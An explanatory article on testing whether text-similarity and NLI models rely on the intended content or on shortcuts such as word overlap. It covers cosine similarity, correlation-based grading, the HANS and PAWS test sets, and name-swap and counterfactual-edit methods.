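# Testing whether a text-similarity model uses the content it should: counterfactual edits, manual swaps and shortcut learning

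## What a similarity score is and what an edit can show

A text-similarity model takes two texts and returns a number for how alike they are. Search engines use these scores to find documents close to a query, and question-and-answer sites use them to catch duplicate questions. The score alone doesn't show why two texts are rated as similar. Two news reports may get 0.85 because they describe the same flood in the same town, or because both are about floods and use the same flood-related words. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out that a single score can mix similarity of meaning, mere relatedness, relevance to a query and simple word overlap. To separate these, a researcher can change one detail in one text, such as the name of the town, and score the pair again.

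Similarity scores are judged against human ratings. From 2012 to 2017, an annual competition in Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) collected sentence pairs with such ratings, and its data are still used as standard tests. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) gives the rating scale, which runs from 0, for no overlap in meaning, to 5, for sentences that mean the same thing. Its example of a 2 pairs a sentence about birds flying out of the nest in groups with one about birds flying into the nest together, because the two are not equivalent but share some details.

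### From two texts to one number

Most systems first turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In the influential *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) started from BERT, a language model that produces one list of numbers for each word or word fragment, and averaged those lists into a single embedding for the whole sentence. They then trained the network on about a million labelled sentence pairs so that sentences with similar meanings would have similar embeddings.

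The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A very crude embedding shows the arithmetic. It gives every word in the vocabulary its own position in the list, with a 1 there if the sentence contains the word and a 0 if it doesn't. One pair from the 2017 competition is "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe". Each sentence has seven distinct words and they share six, so the cosine is 6 / (√7 × √7), or about 0.86. The cosine is high even though human raters gave this pair 1.8 out of 5, because the embedding doesn't record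 who is carrying whom.

Trained embeddings hold much more than a list of words, but the similarity formula does not determine what they hold. *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap* (Lin and Smith, 2019) compared 21 embedding methods by using each to find the 50 sentences closest to the same news sentences, among some 8 million. The overlap between two methods' results ranged from 4% to 62% depending on the pair, so different methods could rate rather different sentences as similar.

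Not every system uses the cosine alone as its score. The overall winner of the 2017 competition included networks that multiplied and subtracted the two embeddings entry by entry and passed the results to further trained layers, which output a rating. Large language models (LLMs) can also give a rating when asked for one.

A second design choice affects what an edit can do. A bi-encoder embeds each text separately and then compares the embeddings, while a cross-encoder reads both texts together. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) describes the cross-encoder as joining the two texts with a special separator and processing them in one pass, so nothing about either text can be computed in advance. This makes it slow. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes 49,995,000 passes (10,000 × 9,999 / 2), which Reimers and Gurevych put at about 65 hours on the hardware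 of the time. Their bi-encoder took about five seconds to compute the 10,000 embeddings and a hundredth of a second to compute the cosines.

The bi-encoder is faster but less accurate. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reviews the Sentence-BERT results and finds it consistently behind the cross-encoder, though sometimes only modestly. The gap was wider, about seven points out of 100, when Reimers and Gurevych tested both designs on arguments about a topic absent from training. They attribute this to the cross-encoder's ability to compare the two texts word by word, whereas a bi-encoder has to place each text in the embedding space separately. The same reasoning applies to place names. A cross-encoder can compare "Lyon" directly with "Porto", but in a bi-encoder the place affects the score only if it changes the embedding of the whole text, which also reflects everything else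 in the text.

### Grading by correlation

To grade a model, researchers run it on pairs that people have already rated and calculate how well the two sets of numbers agree. In the 2017 competition each rating was usually the average of five crowdworkers' answers, and the organisers used Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Reimers and Gurevych argued that Pearson suits the task badly and used Spearman correlation, which has become the norm. *S-SimCSE* (2021) sets out the procedure: replace each score by its rank among all the scores, do the same for the human ratings, and correlate the ranks. Without ties this comes to

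ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The value lies between −1 and 1, and papers usually multiply it by 100.

*Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) and *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) still grade similarity by the Spearman correlation between cosine and human judgement. The second paper compares 26 embedding models and ten LLMs. On ten similarity datasets, the best embedding model averaged 88.8 and the best LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 88.5, a statistical tie. One run through the full set of 37 tasks cost $0.07 with that embedding model and $154 with Gemini. Cheap embeddings compared by cosine are therefore still a sensible default, and it is still worth asking what they respond to.

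Where the human labels are yes or no ("same event", "different event"), a common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold for a "yes" shifts. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive pair scores above a randomly chosen negative pair, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves. Suppose two positive pairs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negative pairs score 0.7 and 0.3. The positive pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) notes that an AUROC of 0 also means perfect separation, but with every negative pair scoring above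 every positive pair.

Spearman correlation and AUROC both depend on the order of the scores and nothing else. Any route to the right order earns full marks.

### Four pairs that two different models get right

The 2017 competition showed that a system could rank mid-table without using word order. The organisers' baseline was the crude word-list embedding described above, which has no access to word order. Its average correlation with human judgement was 53.7, which would have placed it 23rd among 44 systems.

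Suppose raters score a pair of headlines 5 if both report events in the same place and 0 if they don't. One model's scores depend only on topic, and another's only on place.

| Pair | First headline | Second headline | Same topic? | Same place? | Human rating | Topic-only score | Place-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flood closes schools in Lyon | River rises and Lyon pupils go home | yes | yes | 5 | 1 | 1 |
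| 2 | Rail strike halts trains in Osaka | Osaka commuters walk as drivers stay out | yes | yes | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Flood closes schools in Lyon | Osaka commuters walk as drivers stay out | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Rail strike halts trains in Osaka | River rises and Lyon pupils go home | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models have a correlation of 1 with the raters and an AUROC of 1, but the topic-only model has no information about place, which is all the raters were judging. Collecting a thousand more pairs would not distinguish the models if topic and place went together in all of them.

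Here, the place is the intended feature, meaning the content the score should depend on. Topic is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but is not the intended feature. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which demonstrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A simple network learned to sort these pictures almost perfectly, as well as new ones with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, the network did no better than guessing. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have solved the original test, so no result on that test could show which of them the network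 had used.

Language datasets have the same weakness. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) describe an "overlap bias" in tasks that compare two texts, where models rely on the material the texts share instead of doing the real task. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set contains the same bias, so a model that relies on overlap still scores well.

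Checking whether the embedding contains the place isn't enough, because the embedding may contain it while the score hardly depends on it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, found a similar gap in the language model RoBERTa. They trained versions of it on sentences that two rules sorted equally well. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the grammatical rule) and had "the" before "a" (the surface rule). On the test sentences, the two rules gave different answers. Versions with little pretraining could represent the grammatical feature, since they learned it easily when it was the only rule available, but they mostly followed the surface rule when both were available. Only a model pretrained on about 30 billion words regularly followed the grammatical rule instead.

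### Changing one place name

To separate the effect of place from that of topic, we can change the place in a headline and keep the topic. For example, replacing "Lyon" with "Porto" in the second headline of pair 1 gives "River rises and Porto pupils go home". This is a counterfactual edit, which changes one chosen feature of a text and leaves the rest as it was. A swap test compares the scores before and after such an edit to one detail. In 2022, researchers applied this procedure to the locations in full news articles.

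| Pair 1 | Same topic? | Same place? | Human rating | Topic-only score | Place-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | yes | yes | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| After the edit | yes | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two models now give different scores. If the edited pair replaces the original among the four, the topic-only model's correlation drops from 1 to about 0.58, while the place-only model's stays at 1.

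Real models rarely rely on only one feature. A model that mixes the two might score a pair as w × (same topic) + (1 − w) × (same place), where w is any number from 0 to 1. On the original four pairs, every value of w gives the same scores (1, 1, 0 and 0), so we can't determine w from the benchmark. After the edit, pair 1's score falls from 1 to w, and the size of that fall, 1 − w, is the weight on place.

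A fall of 0.3 does not mean that place makes up 30% of the score, because a neural network does not add up separate features. The scale of the scores also differs between models. Some models crowd their embeddings into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts have high cosines, and a fall of 0.05 may be large in such a model but trivial in one with well-spread embeddings. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) finds that on crowded models other measures beat cosine on all seven datasets tested, by 0.030 to 0.087 in Spearman correlation, while on models with well-spread embeddings the gain was never more than 0.002.

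### When a score should move and when it should stay

An edit can test a model only if someone specifies how the output should respond. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed two kinds of expectation from software testing. A directional expectation is that the output will change in a known way, and an invariance expectation is that it will stay the same. Their examples include location swaps of both kinds. Changing the destination in a tweet about an airline should not affect whether the tweet is classified as positive or negative, which is an invariance expectation. Changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of two questions about the population of England should mean that the questions no longer count as duplicates, which is a directional expectation.

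What "should" count therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison.

General-purpose embeddings measure similarity poorly when the purpose is narrow. *FicSim* (2025) splits the similarity of long stories into separate categories and compares each with the cosine similarity from a range of embedding models. The correlations averaged about 12 out of 100, and larger models were not consistently better.

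*PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) tested whether recent models' similarity scores hold when the wording changes but the meaning does not. It used an LLM to reword the texts in nine English similarity datasets, then graded five embedding models against the original human ratings. The correlation fell by 3.9 points out of 100 on average. It fell by more than 10 points on one dataset and rose slightly on the one with the longest texts. Some of the drop may be legitimate, since an LLM judge rated the rewordings at 4.26 out of 5 for sameness of meaning. Correlation can also miss a change in the scores. It would stay the same if rewording lowered every score by the same amount, so for a swap test it is better to look at the scores of individual pairs.

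There are four possible combinations of expectation and result. The table gives an initial interpretation of each for a model meant to match events by place.

| | The score moves | The score stays |
|---|---|---|
| **It should move** (a different town) | The model appears to use the place | The model appears to ignore the place and may rely on a shortcut, such as topic |
| **It should stay** (the same facts in other words) | The model appears to react to wording | The model appears to look past wording |

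The top left cell is the easiest to misread. "Porto" is a different place from "Lyon", but it is also a different word, so a model that counts shared words would lower its score too. The crude word-list embedding would do so without representing what a town is. To rule out this explanation, a researcher needs to know how far the score moves after an edit of similar size that should not matter. The control edits introduced in 2026 serve this purpose.

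## 2017–2020: models that score well by counting shared words

Much of the early evidence that language models pass benchmarks by using the wrong cues came from natural language inference (NLI), another task that compares two texts. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). NLI is closely related to similarity scoring, since two sentences that entail each other mean much the same thing. The datasets for both tasks also share a weakness, because texts with many words in common usually get the "yes" label.

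### Reading only one of the two sentences

In 2017, a simple classifier reached the best published result at choosing the right ending for a short story by comparing the writing style of the two possible endings, without using the story. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) recounts that case and applies the same idea to ten NLI datasets. If a label depends on how two texts relate, a model that sees only one of them should do no better than always guessing the most common label. The paper's model saw only the hypotheses, yet it beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets. On one of them it got 86.6% right, while the best published result from a model with access to both sentences was 80.6%.

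*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traced the cues to how people wrote the sentences. For the large SNLI dataset, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that it entailed, one that it contradicted and one that it left open. A classifier that used only the words and two-word sequences in the new sentences labelled 67.0% of them correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Workers often wrote contradictions by using "nobody" or "no", or by mentioning a cat when the photo showed a dog. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", much as the example in their instructions did.

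These results describe the datasets, and a model trained on both sentences might still ignore the cues. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into pairs the one-sentence classifier got right ("easy") and pairs it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three strong models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Deleting the easy pairs from the training data would not necessarily help. If a researcher removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains only in entailed and neutral sentences and becomes a cue for those labels.

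Hiding one sentence can't reveal a shortcut that depends on comparing both, such as word overlap. The same SNLI data contained this shortcut, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

### HANS: sentences that share words but not meaning

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set called HANS to check whether models had learned to rely on word overlap. It targets the three rules of thumb in the table, where each rule after the first is a special case of the one above it.

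| Heuristic | Assumption | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

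The training data gave good reason to expect models to learn these rules. MultiNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 pairs, has 2,158 that support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep relying on overlap.

For each heuristic, the team wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns that could plausibly do or undergo any of the actions, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis merely because it described something implausible, such as a book reading a student.

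Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right when the answer was entailment. When it wasn't, most scored below 10%, where guessing would have given 50%. Scores this far below chance mean that the models were consistently following a rule that gives the wrong answer, rather than guessing. BERT did somewhat better than the others on lexical overlap but got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

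Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern. The sentences were harder than ordinary NLI data, but crowdworkers got 75% right when the answer was entailment and 77% when it wasn't. BERT didn't seem to lack the necessary grammar either, since separate tests had shown that it could distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the training data, which did little to make models use that grammar when judging entailment. This fits the earlier finding that lightly pretrained versions of RoBERTa could represent a grammatical feature and still rely on a surface one.

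Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data solved most of the problem, and BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs hardly changed. But the models might have memorised the templates, so the team repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT still did well on several of the missing ones. It scored 0% on passive sentences that were entailed, probably because the passives still in its training data were all examples of non-entailment, so it seems to have learned a new shortcut of treating passives as a sign of non-entailment.

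### Why Quora questions reward shared words

The question-and-answer site Quora released over 400,000 pairs of questions, each labelled as duplicates or not. Researchers use these Quora Question Pairs to train and test models that recognise paraphrases. Most of the non-duplicates are pairs of related questions, and few have nearly the same wording.

Lexical overlap is the share of words that two texts have in common. It is usually measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both texts. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) found an average similarity of 0.51 for Quora's paraphrases and 0.34 for its other pairs. The link between overlap and label is even stronger when both texts use exactly the same words. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) counted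 about 1,000 such pairs in the Quora data, and 80% of them were paraphrases.

They illustrate what such data leave out with three flight searches. The table compares two of them with the third, "Flights from New York to Florida".

| Second text | Same meaning? | Shared words | Distinct words in both | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights to Florida from NYC | yes | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Flights from Florida to New York | no | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |

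Word counting ranks these two in the wrong order, but it does well on Quora's own test pairs. A model that represents each question by its words and two-word sequences, and labels a pair as a paraphrase when the cosine similarity exceeds 0.5, is right on 83.2% of pairs, compared with 90.5% for BERT.

### Building pairs that overlap cannot sort

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, including both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Most of the non-paraphrases come from word swapping. A program tags each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. It then rearranges the sentence, moving each word or name only to a position that held one with the same tag. For example, "New York" and "Florida" can swap positions because both are places. A language model estimates how probable each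 new sentence is, and the program discards those that are much less probable than the original. About 3% of candidate sentences passed these filters.

Swapping words doesn't always change the meaning. "What should I prefer study or job?" means the same thing with "job" and "study" reversed. So after human reviewers had corrected or rejected clumsy sentences, five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. They decided that 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs were not. Anyone who edits a text to test a similarity model has the same problem, because the model's score can't be called right or wrong without knowing whether the edit changed the meaning for people.

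To get more paraphrases, the team used software to translate sentences into German and back into English, a method called back-translation. The result often differs from the original in word order or in a word or two. They kept only versions whose word-count vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original's, and raters judged 94.9% of the resulting pairs to be paraphrases. They used this method only for Wikipedia, because the translation software handled Quora questions poorly.

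Replacing "Lyon" with "Porto" changes both the place and the word overlap, so a change in the model's score could come from either. Swapping words avoids this ambiguity. The two flight searches contain exactly the same words, so a model that distinguishes them must use more than the list of words. PAWS therefore tests whether a model distinguishes the origin from the destination, but it can't test whether the model responds to a new place, because both places appear in both sentences.

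### What training on PAWS repaired

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on Quora pairs alone and then on Quora pairs plus about 12,000 PAWS pairs from the same source. The table gives the accuracy of four of them, in percent.

| Model | How it compares the texts | Quora test pairs | PAWS, trained on Quora only | PAWS, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-list model | cosine of separate embeddings | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
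| BiLSTM (reads words in order) | cosine of separate embeddings | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| DIIN | word by word across the pair | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | both texts together | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

Only 31.3% of the Quora-based PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model would be about 30% accurate if it labelled every pair a paraphrase and about 70% accurate if it labelled none. Before the extra training, all four models scored close to 30%. Afterwards, BERT and DIIN scored well above 70%, but the BiLSTM was still below that.

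The experiment therefore shows that BERT was able to distinguish such pairs but had lacked training examples that required it to. The word-list model gained only one point from the same examples, so its problem was its design. BERT's accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs was 90.5% both before and after training on the added examples. That benchmark alone would not have shown any difference between the two versions of BERT, though the first failed on nearly two-thirds of the PAWS pairs and the second on 15%.

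The BiLSTM row is the most relevant to similarity models. The BiLSTM is a bi-encoder, so it has to represent the order of origin and destination in a single embedding, and 12,000 examples weren't enough for it to learn this. More data helped on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, where its accuracy rose from 71.1% to 80.8% when the team first trained it on 656,000 automatically labeled pairs, although BERT reached 91.9% with the same preparation.

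It is much less clear how far the repair extends beyond PAWS. It carried over only partly even between the two halves of PAWS. The team measured this for DIIN using the area under the precision-recall curve, where random scoring gives a value roughly equal to the share of paraphrases in the data.

| DIIN's training data | PAWS from Quora | PAWS from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Quora pairs only | 32.4 | 46.0 |
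| plus PAWS from Quora | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| plus PAWS from Wikipedia | 58.5 | 92.9 |

A model may also learn to recognise how a pair was made. In the Wikipedia half, swapped pairs are mostly non-paraphrases and back-translated pairs are mostly paraphrases, so a model could use traces of the method to predict the label. The team also paired swapped sentences with back-translated ones, which should weaken this cue. Still, the HANS result with passives is a reason to take the risk seriously.

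PAWS also tests only pairs with high word overlap. A model that no longer relies on high overlap to identify paraphrases may still reject paraphrases that share few words. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) addressed this case by collecting paraphrases with as little overlap as possible.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, automatically searched the Quora pairs for patterns that predict the label and found shortcuts other than shared words. When both questions mentioned certain popular topics, such as New Year's resolutions or Donald Trump, 82.9% of the pairs were paraphrases. BERT got 98.4% right when the label fitted this pattern and 56.9% when it didn't. This is a real example of the topic shortcut in the flood and rail-strike headlines. It also makes PAWS results harder to interpret, because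 the two sentences in each pair share their topic as well as their words, and a model could fail by relying on either.

Single words can also predict the label. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, searched a Chinese question-matching dataset for words that came with the same label at least 80% of the time. About 41% of the training pairs contained at least one such word. The word for "handy" occurred in 35 pairs, of which 33 were matches.

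Removing one shortcut may increase a model's reliance on another. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) infer this from image classifiers trained on pictures with telltale backgrounds, watermarks or both. The classifiers relied heavily on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks, and those trained on both performed in between. This makes the concern plausible, but the experiment didn't remove a shortcut from a text model and measure its reliance on others.

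Some improvement is possible without any PAWS examples. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a simple word-list model on Quora and noted the pairs that it never learned or learned and then forgot. Among those pairs, word overlap no longer predicted the label, as the average Jaccard similarity was 0.48 for paraphrases and 0.49 for non-paraphrases. They then gave BERT a second round of training on these pairs alone. Its Quora accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.0%, while its PAWS accuracy rose from 34.5% to 48.8%, which is still lower than it would get by labelling every pair "not a paraphrase".

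### A general account of shortcuts

By 2020, researchers had found similar failures in image recognition, game playing and hiring software. Geirhos and colleagues described them all in one scheme, which sorts the rules a model might learn by where they work. Some rules work only on the training examples. Others also work on new examples from the same source, but only some of those keep working when the source changes. Counting shared words is a shortcut because it works on new Quora pairs but fails on PAWS.

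Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish subtly different colours in a maze, despite having poor colour vision, because they were smelling the paint. They adapt a long-standing maxim from animal psychology into a rule for machine learning, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains the result well enough. One way to apply the rule is to run a deliberately limited model on the same benchmark. On Quora, the word-list model scores within eight points of BERT, which is a reason for caution in citing BERT's 90.5% as evidence that it understands the questions.

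Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on data that differ from the training data in a known way. They set three conditions: the data must really differ, there must be a clear right answer, and most current models should do poorly. HANS and PAWS met all three in 2019. The last condition is good advice on where to spend effort, but a test can be informative without it, for example if it shows that every model lowers its score when the town changes.

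### Larger models and longer training

To measure reliance on overlap, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, defined the HEUR score:

HEUR = accuracy on pairs that fit the heuristic − accuracy on pairs that break it

All the test pairs have high overlap. A model that always follows overlap gets every fitting pair right and every breaking pair wrong, so its HEUR is 100. The table gives some of the results in percent. "Passes" is the number of times the model went through its training data for the task. ELECTRA, like RoBERTa, is a successor to BERT.

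| Model | Passes | Test | Ordinary benchmark | Pairs that fit | Pairs that break | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | HANS | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | HANS | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | HANS | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | HANS | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | PAWS | 91.9 | 94.8 | 23.9 | 70.9 |
| ELECTRA-large | 6 | PAWS | 92.5 | 93.7 | 42.0 | 51.7 |

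On the lexical overlap part of HANS, larger models and longer training greatly reduced the reliance on shared words, while ordinary benchmark accuracy barely changed. HEUR needs to be read together with the two accuracies it is calculated from, because a low value doesn't always mean that a model has learned the right distinction. BERT-base after six passes and RoBERTa-large after one have almost the same HEUR, but their average accuracies over the two groups are about 53% and 91%. RoBERTa-large had largely learned the right distinction, while BERT-base had mostly stopped following overlap without finding anything much better.

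The shortcut was harder to reduce on PAWS. Longer training lowered HEUR for every model tested, but model size had no consistent effect. After six passes, RoBERTa-large had a slightly higher HEUR than RoBERTa-base (70.9 against 68.2). The most accurate model without PAWS training, ELECTRA-large, got 56.6% of the pairs right. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. As evidence, they show that the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa are much better than the smaller ones at predicting words in unusual sentences, but only slightly better in ordinary ones.

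### Large language models and current embeddings

Large language models can do these tasks from a written prompt, without separate training on Quora or MultiNLI. Test results published in 2024 varied widely, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on parts of HANS. On lexical overlap, GPT-4 correctly answered 96.7% of the pairs where the rule holds and all of the pairs where it fails. On the subsequence pairs where the rule fails ("The doctor near the actor danced"), it got 73.5% right.

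The prompt could affect the results as much as the choice of model. With a plain instruction, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got 66.9% of the fitting overlap pairs and 40.7% of the breaking ones right. With three worked examples from MultiNLI in the prompt, it got 100% and 3.6% right, a HEUR of 96.4. With an instruction to reason step by step instead, it got 74.4% and 69.7% right, a HEUR of 4.7.

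Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts unless the prompt asks for reasoning, and *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the same tendency across several studies. This seems to contradict the HEUR results, but the models learned in different ways. The earlier models adjusted their weights over hundreds of thousands of examples, including some that contradicted the shortcut. A prompted model has only a handful of examples, and Song and colleagues suggest that larger models pick up misleading patterns in them more readily. The comparison by size is also less reliable than it appears. With the same three-example prompts, the smallest Llama 2 had no overlap bias, but it got only 40.2% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs right, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. A model that can hardly do the task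 may not be capable enough to use the shortcut.

More recent work still finds some signs that models rely on word overlap. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLMs tend to judge inferences about metaphors less accurately when the two sentences share fewer words. Those pairs also tended to have longer sentences, so overlap may not be the whole explanation. Older models still fail as before when trained in the usual way. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base trained this way gets 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS overlap pairs that aren't entailments. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains the model against them raises the second figure to 54.3%, though the result varied by about 19 points between training runs.

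The most direct recent evidence on similarity scores comes from Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They used triplets made up of an original sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a foil that is worded much like the original but means something different. A model succeeds if its embeddings of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the foil's. Random distances would meet this condition a third of the time.

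The team ran this test at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, two families of general-purpose LLMs, and of two models trained to produce embeddings. In the general-purpose models, overlap caused errors at every layer, though fewer in the later ones. The embedding models were almost perfect when the foil changed an entity, such as a name, but did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

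Swapping New York and Florida changes a relation, whereas replacing "Lyon" with "Porto" changes an entity, so current embedding models should handle the second edit better, at least in a short sentence. Word counting can't easily explain their success with entities, because the foils were chosen to share many words with the original. The models may do less well on a full news article, where one place name is a much smaller part of the text.

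## 2019–2022: editing the input becomes a standard test

HANS and PAWS are collections of sentence pairs built to catch one kind of shortcut. From 2019, several groups developed more general methods that edit ordinary texts and compare a model's output before and after the edit. Some of these methods don't need human labels, because the researcher only has to know how the edit should affect the output.

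### Swapping names and measuring the score

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, tested two models that each take a single text as input. One scores the text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the other its sentiment from −1 to +1. The toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69, although only the name differs.

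The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect comments that contain a pronoun such as "he" or "she". The team took 1,000 comments of at most 50 words from each of four online sources.
2. Replace the pronoun with each name on a list. They used controversial public figures, chosen by how often people edited their Wikipedia pages.
3. Score every version and compare the results.

Starting from pronouns avoids a biased sample, since comments that already name a particular celebrity may come from a particular community. If f(x) is the score of comment x, and xₙ is the same comment with name n inserted, the main measures are

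ScoreSens(n) = average over comments of [f(xₙ) − f(x)]

ScoreDev = average over comments of the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across names

ScoreRange = average over comments of [highest f(xₙ) − lowest f(xₙ)]

ScoreSens measures whether a name raises or lowers scores on average. It can be zero for a name that raises half the scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1. It also includes the effect of replacing a pronoun with a name, regardless of which name is used. ScoreDev and ScoreRange avoid both problems by comparing the names with one another within each comment.

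The average range was 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment, depending on the source of the comments. The sentiment model was more sensitive, even allowing for its scale being twice as wide. The range overstates the effect of a typical swap because it depends on the two most extreme names, and adding names can only widen it. The standard deviation was about 0.02 for toxicity and 0.07 to 0.08 for sentiment.

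Small changes in score can still change decisions. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the set of comments labelled toxic before a swap with the set labelled toxic afterwards. The Jaccard distance between the two sets (the share of comments in either set that were not in both) was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold for calling a comment toxic.

The method assumes that the name shouldn't matter, which isn't always true. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores, so Prabhakaran and colleagues rely on averages over many varied comments instead of single sentences. For a model meant to match news events by place, nearly every place name should matter. A researcher can still calculate the average change in the similarity score, but would look for a large fall instead of a small one.

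Others have used the same method to test how models treat groups of people. *Automated Ableism* (2023) added terms for disabled people to sentences and found that this lowered the scores from two common sentiment tools, VADER and TextBlob, by 0.25 and 0.21 for some groups.

### Rewriting a text until its label changes

Turning a negative film review into a positive one is harder to automate than swapping names. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to do it. The workers had to make the opposite label true, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. In one review, "3 stars out of 10" became "8 stars out of 10", and in others workers added sarcasm or replaced adjectives. The team rejected about 2% of the revisions and kept one revised version of each of 2,440 reviews.

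They did the same for natural language inference, using pairs from SNLI. For each pair, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then rewrote the premise in the same way. Three other workers checked each result, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. The whole project cost $10,778.

Two people rarely make the same minimal edit. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed had an average Jaccard similarity of 25.5%, and the similarity was lower for longer reviews. A single edit therefore tests a model on just one of many possible ways to make the same change in meaning.

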